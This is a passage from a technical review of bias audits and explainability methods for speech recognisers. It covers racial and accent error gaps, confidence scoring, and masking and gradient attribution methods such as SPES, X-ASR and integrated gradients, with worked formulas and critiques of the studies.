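perplexity = exp( −(1/(N−1)) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ), summed from i = 2 to N

If a model gives every next word a probability of 1/50, its perplexity is 50, as though it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. The companies' language models were private, so the researchers used three public ones instead. All three had lower perplexity on the Black speakers' transcripts. Some features of the dialect did raise perplexity. For GPT-2, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But the Black speakers in the sample used fewer distinct words, which makes text easier to predict.

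For the most direct test, the researchers found 206 cases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said the same phrase of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a". Every service still made more errors on the Black speakers' versions.

| Comparison | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| WER, all snippets, average of five services | 35% | 19% |
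| Spoken words found in Google's rebuilt vocabulary | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |
| WER, identical phrases, average of five services | 19% | 10% |

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came mainly from the acoustic models, and suggested that the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black Americans. The identical phrases are good evidence that a gap can arise without a difference in wording, but weaker evidence that wording contributed nothing. On these phrases, the ratio between the groups stayed at about two to one, but the difference fell from 16 points to about 10, perhaps only because short, common phrases are easier for everyone. The phrases also came from the same interviews, so differences in region and recording equipment remained.

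*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) controlled for more of this. All 16 speakers were long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest and read words from a list in the frame "write ___ today". Averaged over the 2022 versions of services from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM, the WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The result supports pronunciation as a cause, but each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice can move an average considerably. IBM's service also had the same WER, 21%, for African American and white speakers, which does not fit well with the paper's statement that the gaps were consistent across systems.

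They then tried to identify the sounds involved. Linguists had written down how each speaker pronounced each word, and the researchers compared this with the dictionary pronunciation of the word that the service produced. Many people in the region pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike. If a speaker who pronounces them differently said "caught" and the service wrote "cot", the comparison recorded an error on that vowel. Vowel differences of this kind were associated with errors in all four services, most strongly for African American speakers. In a manual check of 200 errors, about 85% of those that the method had attributed to pronunciation had the expected feature in the audio, though this doesn't prove that the feature caused the error.

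### Changing one factor at a time

An auditor can narrow down a cause by making recordings specifically for the audit. To test wording, one person can read both "he's a pastor" and "he a pastor". To test accent, people with different accents can read the same sentence in the same room with the same microphone. To test noise, the auditor can mix a refrigerator's hum into one recording of "I'd like an apple" at increasing volume and note when the transcript changes. To test speed, the auditor can use software to speed up or slow down the sentence without changing its pitch.

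If an auditor changes only one property of a recording and the transcript changes, the edit caused the difference, provided the recogniser gives the same output for the same input. The auditor should check this by submitting the unedited file several times, since Whisper's text can vary between runs. Vendors also update their services without notice, so Mei and colleagues collected both groups' transcripts from each service on the same day.

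Stretching a recording to simulate slow speech can leave artefacts that affect the recogniser more than the slower speed does, and it doesn't reproduce the way people pronounce words differently when they talk slowly. Changing one factor at a time can also miss combinations, such as an accent that causes few errors in a quiet room but many in a noisy one. Auditors can test pairs of factors, but the number of recordings they need grows quickly as they add factors.

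When the recordings already exist, auditors often use a statistical model instead. In Mei and colleagues' model, aphasia was associated with a WER about 7 points higher among recordings with the same share of silence, background noise and other measured characteristics. Each additional 10 percentage points of silence was associated with a WER about 2 points higher. Unmeasured characteristics could account for part of these associations.

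### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Large racial gaps appeared again in more recent healthcare recordings. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, studied conversations between patients and nurses in home care. With Amazon's general transcription service, the median WER was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

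The broadest evidence on change over time concerns English accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets that their developers had not used for testing. For each dataset, it measured the gap between a standard accent, American or southern British, and the accent with the highest WER on average. Over the whole period, the average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English in readings from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in only two datasets. In one of those, it then grew with each of the latest releases and returned to its historical average.

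Some newer systems were much worse for particular speakers. On one set of short sentences read by people with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model. Metzger and colleagues attribute such setbacks to the tests that developers run. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports considered accent diversity at all, so a developer would notice worse performance on standard American English but could easily miss it on other accents.

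The design of this study makes progress hard to detect. Sixteen systems give little statistical power, and choosing the worst accent in each dataset makes the gaps as large as possible. The sequence also mixes products built for different purposes. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, so its poor performance on English is weak evidence of what a customer choosing the best English recogniser would have got. Even so, in one of the datasets where the gap narrowed, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points.

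Results for Dutch are similar. Zhang and colleagues tested nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. They tested Microsoft's again a year later and found that updates did not always improve accuracy or reduce the gaps between groups. When speakers read aloud, every system made more errors on native Dutch children than on teenagers or older adults. But for most systems, limited proficiency in Dutch and severe speech impairment mattered more than age, gender or region.

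Google's Chirp 2 was the most accurate system on the ordinary Dutch recordings but the least accurate on the speech of a man with severe dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. Many of its errors on his speech were invented text. He was the only such speaker in the test, so the ranking may not hold for others.

Results from English may also overstate how well recognisers work in other languages. In *Evaluating ASR for aphasia* (2026), errors in the grammatical form of words reached 43% in French transcripts, compared with 30% in English.

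Together, the audits give little reason to expect that newer recognisers will close these gaps without deliberate work. The newest system audited dates from November 2025, so a hospital buying a recogniser in late 2026 would have to test it on its own patients.

### Flagging doubtful words

Confidence scores may help a doctor find the wrong words in a particular transcript, which a group's error rate can't do. Some services return a score for each word, based on the probabilities that the recogniser computes during transcription. Software can then highlight low-scoring words for a person to check against the audio.

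These scores need careful reading with a decoder like Whisper's, because a wrong word can score highly if it fits the preceding text. Later words in an invented sentence may also score highly, since each one follows naturally from the last.

Some vendors provide no scores. Javadi, Yuksel and colleagues (2024), in *Word-Level ASR Quality Estimation for Efficient Corpus Sampling and Post-Editing*, proposed a substitute that needs only the transcript. Their tool, NoRefER (for "no reference error rate"), is a language model with 117 million parameters that estimates the quality of a transcript without a correct version to compare it with. To find suspect words, they use NoRefER's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others. They scale the weights by the size of the vectors involved, average them over the model's layers, and give each word the highest score among its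 tokens. The highest-scoring words are the ones to check.

NoRefER was tested on English, French and Spanish transcripts from six commercial recognisers. One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a wrong word gets a higher score than a correct one in the same transcript. Guessing gives 0.50. NoRefER reached 0.69, compared with 0.62 for Whisper's confidence scores and 0.74 for those from a CTC model.

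Javadi and colleagues describe NoRefER's results as superior to confidence scores. That holds for a different measure, F1, which combines the share of flagged words that were wrong with the share of wrong words that were flagged. When each method flagged a tenth of the words, NoRefER scored 0.75, Whisper's confidence 0.64 and CTC's 0.57. A customer who already receives good confidence scores may have little reason to switch, but one who receives only text gets a way to find errors that is clearly better than chance.

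NoRefER never receives the audio, so it has no evidence of an error when a recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen" in a sentence where both make sense. It might also flag correct transcripts of people whose grammar differs from the standard, given how GPT-2 treated "he a pastor". Its attention weights can direct an editor to a doubtful word. They don't show how the recogniser came to write that word, because they belong to NoRefER, although Javadi and colleagues present the tool as a way to explain recognisers.

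### Causes that queries leave open

Suppose an audit finds that a recogniser writes "cot" when certain speakers say "caught", whatever the microphone or the surrounding words. At least two faults could cause this. The encoder may turn the two vowels into almost identical vectors, so the decoder can't tell them apart. Or the encoder may keep them distinct, but the decoder favours the word that was more common in its training text. Training on more recordings of these speakers might fix the first fault, while the second might require a change to the decoder.

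Further queries can change how likely each of these explanations is. For example, if the error disappears in sentences where only "caught" makes sense, the decoder evidently uses context. But the encoder could still be failing to separate the vowels clearly, with context making up for it. Querying the model with parts of a recording silenced also leaves the steps between sound and text unobserved.

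Koenecke and colleagues' conclusion about acoustic models also assumed separate acoustic and language models. In Whisper, one network does both jobs. An audit of Whisper can still separate the effects of pronunciation and wording, but these are properties of the speech, and neither corresponds to a single part of the network. Even finding accent information in the network doesn't guarantee that the performance gap between accents can be repaired. In *ACES* (2026), an experiment on the open model Wav2Vec2, weakening that information sometimes widened the gap.

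## Explaining a transcript by masking parts of the audio

Masking methods silence or cover one part of a recording at a time, run the recogniser again and measure how much the output changes. After enough runs, each part has a score for the saliency map. An auditor can also test a possible cause by changing one property of the whole recording, such as its background noise.

The simplest version masks one part at a time. An investigator might cut the apple sentence into 15 slices of 100 milliseconds and silence each in turn. This takes only 15 reruns, but it fails when speech is redundant. If either half of the vowel is enough for the recogniser to write "apple", silencing one half changes nothing, and both halves score zero even though the word depends on the vowel. Most methods therefore mask several parts at once. Fifteen slices allow 32,768 combinations, so these methods test a random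 sample of them and use a rule to divide credit among parts masked together.

### Three ways to rank frames

Wu and colleagues built three such rules into their 2023 framework, X-ASR. Its 32-millisecond frames divide the apple sentence into about 47 pieces. In the published test, X-ASR made 100 altered copies of each recording by setting some frames to zero, then had the recogniser transcribe them all.

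X-ASR labels a new transcript "correct" if it matches the transcript of the unaltered recording closely enough, even if that original transcript was wrong. If the recogniser originally transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", a masked copy that still produces "fifty" is labelled correct. Under the strict criterion in the test, a single different word made a transcript incorrect. The looser criterion used Sentence-BERT, a model that represents a sentence's meaning as a vector, and accepted any transcript whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original's.

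The first rule comes from software testing, where it is known as statistical fault localisation. Programmers suspect a line of code if it runs often in failed tests and rarely in successful ones. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, applied this to the pixels of an image, and X-ASR applies it to frames. A frame ranks highly if masking it often coincides with a changed transcript. One common formula, Ochiai's, becomes

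score = c₁ / √((c₁ + c₀)(c₁ + s₁))

Here c₁ is the number of copies that lack the frame and have a changed transcript, c₀ the number that keep the frame and have a changed transcript, and s₁ the number that lack the frame but have the same transcript as before. Suppose 40 of the 100 copies have changed transcripts and 20 copies lack a certain frame. If 16 of those 20 changed, the frame scores 16/√(40 × 20), or 0.57. If only 8 changed, which is what chance would produce, it scores 0.28. (Both papers print the counts with masked and unmasked the other way round. Taken literally, that would rank the most important pieces last.)

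The second rule, causal responsibility, handles redundancy explicitly. It comes from Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*. A part of the recording counts as a cause of the transcript if there is a set of other parts, called a witness, that meets two conditions. Masking any or all of the witness leaves the transcript correct, and masking the witness together with the part makes it incorrect. If the smallest witness has k parts, then

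responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Suppose the apple sentence has four parts, and the transcript stays the same as long as part 1 and at least one of parts 2 and 3 remain. Masking part 1 alone changes the transcript, so k is 0 and part 1's responsibility is 1. Masking part 2 changes the transcript only if part 3 is also masked, so k is 1 and part 2 gets 1/2, as does part 3. Masking part 4 never changes the transcript, so it gets 0. X-ASR's pseudocode omits the condition that masking the part must change the label, although the paper's text includes it. Without that condition, all four parts would get the same score.

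The algorithm then splits the parts with some responsibility into smaller parts and repeats the calculation. The result can depend on where the first cuts fall, so Chockler and colleagues average the results over several ways of dividing the input.

The third rule is the linear formula of LIME, the method that *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced:

label ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if a copy keeps that frame and 0 if the copy masks it. LIME fits the weights w to the labels of the copies, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original, and uses each weight as that frame's score. A formula that only adds up frames cannot express that either part 2 or part 3 is enough, so it can only give both a moderate weight.

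To turn each ranking into an explanation, X-ASR masks every frame, then restores frames from the top of the ranking down until the transcript counts as correct again. The restored frames are sufficient to produce the transcript, but they may not be the smallest sufficient set, because a frame restored early can become unnecessary once others are restored.

### Size against consistency

Wu and colleagues tested X-ASR with three recognisers (Google's service, Sphinx and DeepSpeech) on 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers. They measured the size of an explanation as the share of a clip's frames it contains, and consistency as the share of frames in the explanation for Google that also appeared in the explanation for another recogniser.

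| Consistency with Google | Fault localisation | Causal | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx, looser criterion | 81% | 61% | 80% |
| DeepSpeech, looser criterion | 67% | 60% | 67% |
| Sphinx, strict criterion | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| DeepSpeech, strict criterion | 96% | 98% | 89% |

The causal method had the highest consistency under the strict criterion, but its explanations there contained 92% of the frames on average. An investigator can learn little from an explanation that large about which parts of the recording the recogniser needed. The size also makes high consistency almost automatic, because two explanations that each contain 92% of the frames must have at least 91% of their frames in common.

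Explanations should be large under this criterion, because a recogniser needs some sound from nearly every word to reproduce a sentence exactly. Under the looser criterion, the causal method gave the smallest explanations and LIME the largest. Wu and colleagues preferred fault localisation with the looser criterion as a compromise, with an average size of 56% and a consistency of 74%. If explanations for the other recognisers were about as large, chance alone would give a consistency of about 56%, so chance does not account for all of the agreement. In the table, LIME is more consistent than the causal method under the looser criterion, which contradicts their conclusion that both other methods beat LIME on size and consistency.

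Consistency is also a doubtful measure of quality, because Google's service and Sphinx may rely on different sounds, and accurate explanations of the two should then differ. A more informative test would give one model only the part of the input that was sufficient for another. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026) tests whether a minimal set of frequencies that suffices for one audio classifier also suffices for others.

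Another weakness is that the method used only 100 altered copies. Wu and colleagues set the share of frames to mask at 5%. If the share stayed near 5%, a given frame would be masked in only about five copies, too few for a stable ranking. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 altered copies for each image.

### From whole sentences to single tokens

A lawyer who disputes the word "fifty" needs an explanation of that word, not the whole sentence. An older method, Bubble Noise, explains individual words. Mandel introduced it in 2016 and later developed it with Trinh. It covers the spectrogram with noise except in randomly placed elliptical "bubbles", where the speech remains audible. For each word, it records whether the word changed, then scores each region by how strongly the amount of noise there correlates with the changes. The method needs many runs, and its bubbles have a fixed shape that doesn't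 follow the patterns in the speech.

Bubble Noise also doesn't account for the words the decoder has already generated. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for models that generate one token at a time. For each token, it produces one map of the spectrogram and another of the earlier tokens.

SPES first divides the spectrogram into patches, using an image-processing algorithm that groups neighbouring points of similar energy. The borders therefore tend to follow visible features such as formants, the bands of energy that distinguish one vowel from another. SPES does this at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. For speech recognition, the number of patches stops growing once a recording exceeds 7.5 seconds, because there would otherwise be too many possible combinations of patches for the number of masks used.

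In each run, SPES masks every patch with a probability of one half. It holds the earlier tokens fixed and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the mask. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) is the original probability of token v, Q(v) is its probability after masking, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.9 and "ample" 0.1, and masking changes both to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence is zero if masking leaves every probability unchanged.

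SPES then averages the results:

S = Σᵢ rᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) / Σᵢ(1 − Mᵢ)

The change in run i is rᵢ. For a given patch, Mᵢ is 0 if run i masked it and 1 if not. The patch's score is the average of rᵢ over the runs that masked it. Here is a small example for the token "apple", with three patches and four masks.

| Run | Refrigerator hum | Vowel | Final "l" | Change r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | masked | masked | kept | 2.0 |
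| 2 | kept | masked | masked | 2.4 |
| 3 | masked | kept | masked | 0.4 |
| 4 | kept | kept | masked | 0.3 |

- Hum: (2.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.2
- Vowel: (2.0 + 2.4) / 2 = 2.2
- Final "l": (2.4 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 1.03

The vowel correctly ranks first, but the hum ranks above the "l", even though masking both in run 3 changed little. Most of the hum's score comes from run 1, in which the vowel was also masked. With thousands of random masks, the hum and the "l" would each be masked in about half of the runs that mask the vowel, which would raise both scores by about the same amount. A patch's score is therefore meaningful only relative to other patches' scores.

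SPES repeats the procedure for the earlier tokens, replacing some of their vectors with zeros while leaving the audio intact. Masking audio and text together gave much worse maps in preliminary tests. There are far fewer tokens than patches, so SPES masked each token more often, which may have blurred the map of the audio.

Finally, SPES rescales the two maps to the same average and spread before combining them. Fucci and colleagues say that the combined scores reflect how much the audio and the earlier text each mattered. This claim needs some caution because rescaling removes the overall size of the effect, which an investigator would want to see when a recogniser may have invented a word from context. Comparing the raw divergences after masking all the audio and then all the text would be a more direct test.

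### Deletion and size scores

Fucci and colleagues evaluated the maps with two measures, neither of which requires knowing the true explanation. One of them, the deletion score, tests faithfulness. They removed the highest-scoring 5% of the spectrogram, then the next 5%, and so on, measuring the WER at each step and capping it at 100%. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the highest-scoring parts are the ones the recogniser needs, the WER rises quickly and the area is large.

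The size score measures how concentrated a map is. Software finds the share of the spectrogram scoring above each threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, and again takes the area under the curve. That area is roughly the map's average score, so a size of 30 means an average of about 0.3. Lower is better, but a concentrated map can still highlight the wrong place. X-ASR measures size as the share of frames needed to recover the transcript, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

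Fucci and colleagues tested SPES on a speech recogniser with 113 million parameters that they had trained themselves. It transcribed English TED talks from the MuST-C collection. They compared SPES with Bubble Noise, which they had improved by adding KL divergence and a map of earlier tokens, and with a method that masked individual points of the spectrogram instead of patches. They also removed parts of SPES one at a time.

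| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Size (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual points | 71.39 | 47.85 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.02 | 36.92 |
| SPES | 92.54 | 29.71 |
| SPES with one level of detail | 92.22 | 29.94 |
| SPES with a fixed grid of patches | 90.73 | 33.31 |
| SPES with the same number of patches for every recording | 92.37 | 30.45 |
| SPES with the token's own probability instead of KL | 87.44 | 29.85 |

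A deletion score of 92.54 means that the WER averaged about 93% over the full sequence of removals, so removing a small part of the spectrogram must have ruined most transcripts. KL divergence contributed most to this result. With an 8,000-token vocabulary, a mask can shift probability among the other tokens while barely changing the chosen token's probability, and KL divergence measures that shift. Patches that follow the sound mainly made the maps more compact.

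The comparison with Bubble Noise is uneven because SPES used 20,000 masks of each spectrogram and Bubble Noise used 1,000, as Bubble Noise masks took much longer to compute. When SPES also used 1,000 masks with its usual patches, its deletion score fell to 75.22 and its size score worsened to 39.54, behind Bubble Noise. Much larger patches gave 79.71 and 26.91, better than Bubble Noise on both measures. SPES therefore still has an advantage with equal numbers of masks, but an investigator with limited computing time needs to use larger patches.

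The deletion test may favour SPES because it removes sound by setting points to zero, as SPES does when making its maps, whereas Bubble Noise adds noise. Neither baseline is a map of the loudest areas, which would show how much of the score comes from removing speech instead of background. The test also averages the maps of all the tokens in a sentence before removing anything, so the score would be the same if SPES had swapped the maps of "I'd" and "apple".

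Other checks concern individual tokens. Fucci and colleagues found that scores were higher, on average, while the speaker was saying the word than at other times. Maps for "so" highlighted frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of an "s" has its energy, and maps for "no" highlighted the low murmur of an "n" at around 300 hertz. Punctuation marks had diffuse audio maps, as one would expect if the model chose them mainly from the text. For a closing bracket, the earlier token with the highest score was often the opening bracket. These results make SPES more plausible, and the matching time spans are some evidence of faithfulness. Later studies have treated SPES as an established tool. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) keeps the top 3% of points in each SPES map to study which acoustic cues a recogniser uses, and *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) uses SPES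 maps as a reference for judging attention.

### Cost and access

A SPES explanation of one recording takes 20,000 model runs with masked audio and another 2,000 with masked tokens. A ten-minute medical appointment, cut into 30-second segments, would need 400,000 runs for the audio alone. The method may be acceptable for explaining one disputed sentence in court, but hardly for every note a clinic produces.

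Fucci and colleagues did not test SPES on Whisper, partly because larger models need more computation. Whisper's largest version has about 14 times as many parameters as their recogniser. They also wanted to study translation from English into German and Spanish, and Whisper translates only into English. SPES could in principle be applied to Whisper, but they measured the deletion score on a small model whose training included spectrograms with patches set to zero. A model without that training could react differently to the masks.

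SPES also needs more access to the model than X-ASR does. X-ASR requires only the text a system returns, so Wu and colleagues could use it to explain Google's service. SPES requires the probability of every token and the ability to fix the earlier tokens and blank out their vectors. A hospital whose vendor returns only text can't use SPES without the vendor's help.

### Later methods

An ordinary map for "fifty" highlights everything that helped the model write the word, including the "f", which "fifteen" shares. The lawyer's question is narrower: why "fifty" and not "fifteen"? Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, adapted SPES to questions of this form, which they call contrastive. Their score for a mask is

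p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) − p̃(t) / (p̃(t) + p̃(f))

where t is the word the model wrote, f is the alternative, and p and p̃ are the probabilities before and after masking. Competing words may have different numbers of tokens, so the method first works out a probability for each whole word.

Text researchers had usually subtracted the alternative's drop in probability from the chosen word's drop, which can rank the wrong sound first. Suppose "fifty" starts at 0.60 and "fifteen" at 0.02. Masking the shared "f" cuts both probabilities by 90%, to 0.06 and 0.002. Masking the end of the word changes them to 0.40 and 0.30. The older score is 0.52 for the "f" and 0.48 for the ending, while the new score is 0 for the "f" and 0.40 for the ending.

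Conti and colleagues tested this on speech translation, where a model translating "I am curious" may have to choose a masculine or feminine form for the speaker. When they removed the top 5% of the points that favoured a feminine form in English-to-French translation, the model switched to the masculine for more than 70% of the words for which it still produced either form. When they removed points that favoured a masculine form, the switch rate levelled off at about 30%, perhaps because the model uses the masculine by default and no particular sound triggers it. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a follow-up on the same task, found that hiding between 1% and 20% of the most important points reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of examples across languages and models. Conti and colleagues suggest using the method for words that sound alike. That would suit recognition errors well, but these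 two tests don't establish that the method works for them.

Other recent work divides credit by Shapley values, a rule from game theory. If the masked parts are restored one by one, each part's contribution is the change in the output when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Unlike the SPES average, it gives no credit to a hum that has no effect whether or not the vowel is masked. The exact calculation becomes impossible with more than a few dozen parts, so researchers sample orders. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) calculates a value for each input feature and each output token in recognisers that combine sound with video of the speaker's lips, so researchers can compare the contributions of sound and video. *TRACE* (2026) similarly masks short windows of the waveform, but for models that answer questions about a recording, such as whether a dog barked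 before a door slammed.

*Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) tested several masking methods on Whisper Large v3. On its version of the deletion test, where lower is better, LIME scored 0.72, a Shapley method 0.68 and masking continuous stretches of audio 0.60. The paper's own method, which mainly uses the model's attention, scored 0.45. These results suggest that the older masking methods do poorly on Whisper, but the paper did not test SPES, the best masking method.

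### What replaces the masked sound

Masking does more than remove information, because the model has to receive something in place of the masked audio. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of replacement affects three models that label everyday sounds. In the first test, which replaced entire recordings, one model labelled zeros as silence. It labelled the average energy at each frequency as mains hum for 857 of 1,100 clips, and random noise as white noise for 969.

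When recordings were partly masked, between 41% and 77% of the change in output was unrelated to the shift between the original result and the fully masked one. Methods that follow only the score of the label they explain, such as LIME, can't detect this change. A method using KL divergence would detect some of it, but might then rate a patch as important because its replacement sounded like something new. The models tested were classifiers, so the percentages may differ for recognisers.

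Masking creates a related problem for recognisers, because it can cause new errors that have little to do with the missing sound. X-ASR, for example, replaces frames with digital silence, and Mei and colleagues found that Whisper sometimes invents text when silence is added to a recording. SPES rescales the spectrogram before setting points to zero, so the zeros represent average energy, and its recogniser was trained on data with such gaps. García-Peguinho and colleagues found that this kind of training roughly halved one measure of instability under zero masks.

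A gap also makes the decoder predict the missing words from context. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) blanks out 10% to 30% of the audio to make recognisers rely on learned language patterns. If "apple" stays in the transcript when its own sound is masked, the decoder can evidently predict the word from the rest of the audio, but this doesn't show that it did so when it had the full recording. An investigator can at least repeat the masking with silence, average energy and noise, and distrust any part of the map that appears with only one of them.

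### Choosing the pieces

The masked pieces have to be large enough for their loss to affect the transcript. In a small check with four speakers, *AnomaSense* (2026) compared removing scattered points of the waveform with removing continuous stretches, using a recogniser trained on masked speech. Removing scattered points made little difference until about 80% were missing, but removing half of the audio in continuous stretches raised the WER to nearly 70%. Individual samples are therefore almost useless as units for masking, because the recogniser can fill the gaps from neighbouring samples. Masking individual points of the spectrogram has a similar weakness, which probably contributed to that baseline's poor scores against SPES.

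Frames of 32 milliseconds avoid the worst of this, but they can only show when something mattered. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) criticise X-ASR for this in *Explainability for Speech Models*. X-ASR's explanations of Sphinx and DeepSpeech cover only time, although both models receive information about frequency. Patches cover both time and frequency, but a doctor or a lawyer can't read a spectrogram, so someone with training has to interpret the map.

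Phonemes and words are easier to understand. In the master's thesis *Explainable AI for Speech Data*, Gatto (2025) masks single phonemes or groups of neighbouring phonemes. The models recognise what a speaker wants, such as switching on a light, and don't produce transcripts. Software must first find where each phoneme starts and ends, and any mistake distorts the explanation.

Researchers disagree about whether to start with units like these. *Explainability for Speech Models* argues that explanations should score the smallest units first and then add the scores up into phonemes or words, because a model may not use the boundaries people perceive. But in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found the standard methods generally unreliable on speech, except when they masked whole words in tasks that depend on words.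 In speech recognition, masking a whole word often has a predictable result, since masking "apple" will usually remove "apple" from the transcript. Word masks are more useful for finding out whether the sound of one word affected another, while explaining an error such as "fifty" for "fifteen" requires smaller masks.

Some causes of a transcript have no specific location in the audio to mask. "You got the joke right" and "You got the joke, right?" contain the same words but differ in pause and intonation. *Explainability for Speech Models* describes how Pastor and colleagues (2024) handled such qualities in speech classifiers by altering a recording's pitch, speaking rate or background noise and checking whether the prediction changed. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) instead applies causal responsibility to the frequencies in a sound, also for classifiers. With a speech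 recogniser, an investigator could flatten the pitch of the second sentence, keep the pause and see whether the question mark disappears from the transcript.

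## Tracing a transcript with gradients and attention

SPES runs a recogniser 20,000 times on masked audio to explain one recording. An investigator who has the model's weights can explain it with far less computation. Some methods calculate how sensitive each token is to each point of the spectrogram, and others use the attention weights that the network already computes while transcribing. Customers of a closed service can't use either kind of method because they don't have access to the model's internals.

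### Plain gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. If x is the spectrogram, the saliency of the point at time t and frequency f for token yᵢ is

saliency(t, f) = | ∂ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x) / ∂x(t, f) |

If raising the value at one point by 0.01 lowers the log-probability of "apple" by 0.002, the saliency of that point is about 0.2. Software computes gradients by working backwards through the network from the output, as it does during training. One backward pass gives the saliency of every point for one token. The apple sentence fills 150 columns of 80 values, so one pass replaces 12,000 separate tiny edits.

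A good map of this kind should usually peak for a word where the speaker says that word. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, tested this on sixteen models. They gave each model the correct transcript, reduced each token's map to one value per time step, and used a search procedure to place the words in order. The table shows the average error in the start and end times of words in Buckeye, a collection of spontaneous American speech. The last column shows the error for timings taken from the model's own output or attention.

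| Recogniser | Gradient | Model's own timing |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | 53 ms | 49 ms |
| Canary-Qwen | 99 ms | 211 ms |
| Parakeet CTC | 117 ms | 99 ms |
| FastConformer CTC (streaming) | 158 ms | 366 ms |

Canary-Qwen is an NVIDIA recogniser with a language model as its decoder. The streaming model transcribes while the speaker is still talking, and its own output places word starts 415 milliseconds late on average. Its encoder shifts information in time, and an earlier study found an encoder that reversed the order. Gradients can correct much of this shift because they trace the output back to the sound. With Whisper, the error fell to 39 milliseconds when the researchers took the gradient three quarters of the way through the encoder, the best of the six depths they tried.

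These results make the raw maps look tidier than they are. Gradients are also active in silent frames, so Zeyer and colleagues gave quiet frames less weight. Their search procedure also rules out words in the wrong order. For Whisper's Base model, the error rose from 75 to 152 milliseconds when they used a simpler procedure without the loudness weighting or any allowance for silence between words. Anyone investigating a hallucination should look at the unweighted map, because quiet frames may have triggered the hallucination.

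Correct timing is also only indirect evidence of faithfulness. If a recogniser infers "apple" from the rest of the sentence, a faithful map will highlight that context rather than the word itself.

Tracing a transcript this way takes much less computation than SPES. On one graphics processor, transcribing with Whisper Large v3 and computing the gradients took a total of about 0.3 seconds per second of audio. At that rate, a ten-minute appointment would take about three minutes.

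### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Plain gradients can miss redundant evidence, just as masking one slice at a time can. Let a and b be the strength of the two halves of the vowel in "apple", each 0 in silence and 1 in the recording, and suppose the model's score for the word is the smaller of 1 and a + b. In the recording, a + b is 2, so a slight change to either half leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, even though the score depends entirely on the vowel.

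Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this by starting from a baseline input x′ that contains no signal and moving in a straight line to the real input x. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in that input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the score being explained, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the recording). In the vowel example with silence as the baseline, the score rises until α reaches one half and then stays flat. The gradient for each half of the vowel is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each half of the vowel gets a score of 0.5. The two add up to 1, the difference between the model's score for the recording and its score for silence. The scores for the parts of a recording always add up to this difference. Software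 approximates the integral by adding up gradients at small steps. With 50 steps, explaining one token takes 50 backward passes.

The user has to choose the baseline. The 2017 paper recommends an input that conveys "a complete absence of signal", such as a black image. Silence is the obvious counterpart for sound, and Shen and colleagues used it for speech classifiers. *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (2026) used a waveform of zeros so that the scores would reflect sounds relative to their absence.

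Silence has a serious drawback as a baseline for speech recognition. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that inputs close to a zero baseline never appear on the attribution map, because their difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is almost zero. If a long pause leads Whisper to invent a sentence, integrated gradients with a silent baseline will give the pause a score near zero.

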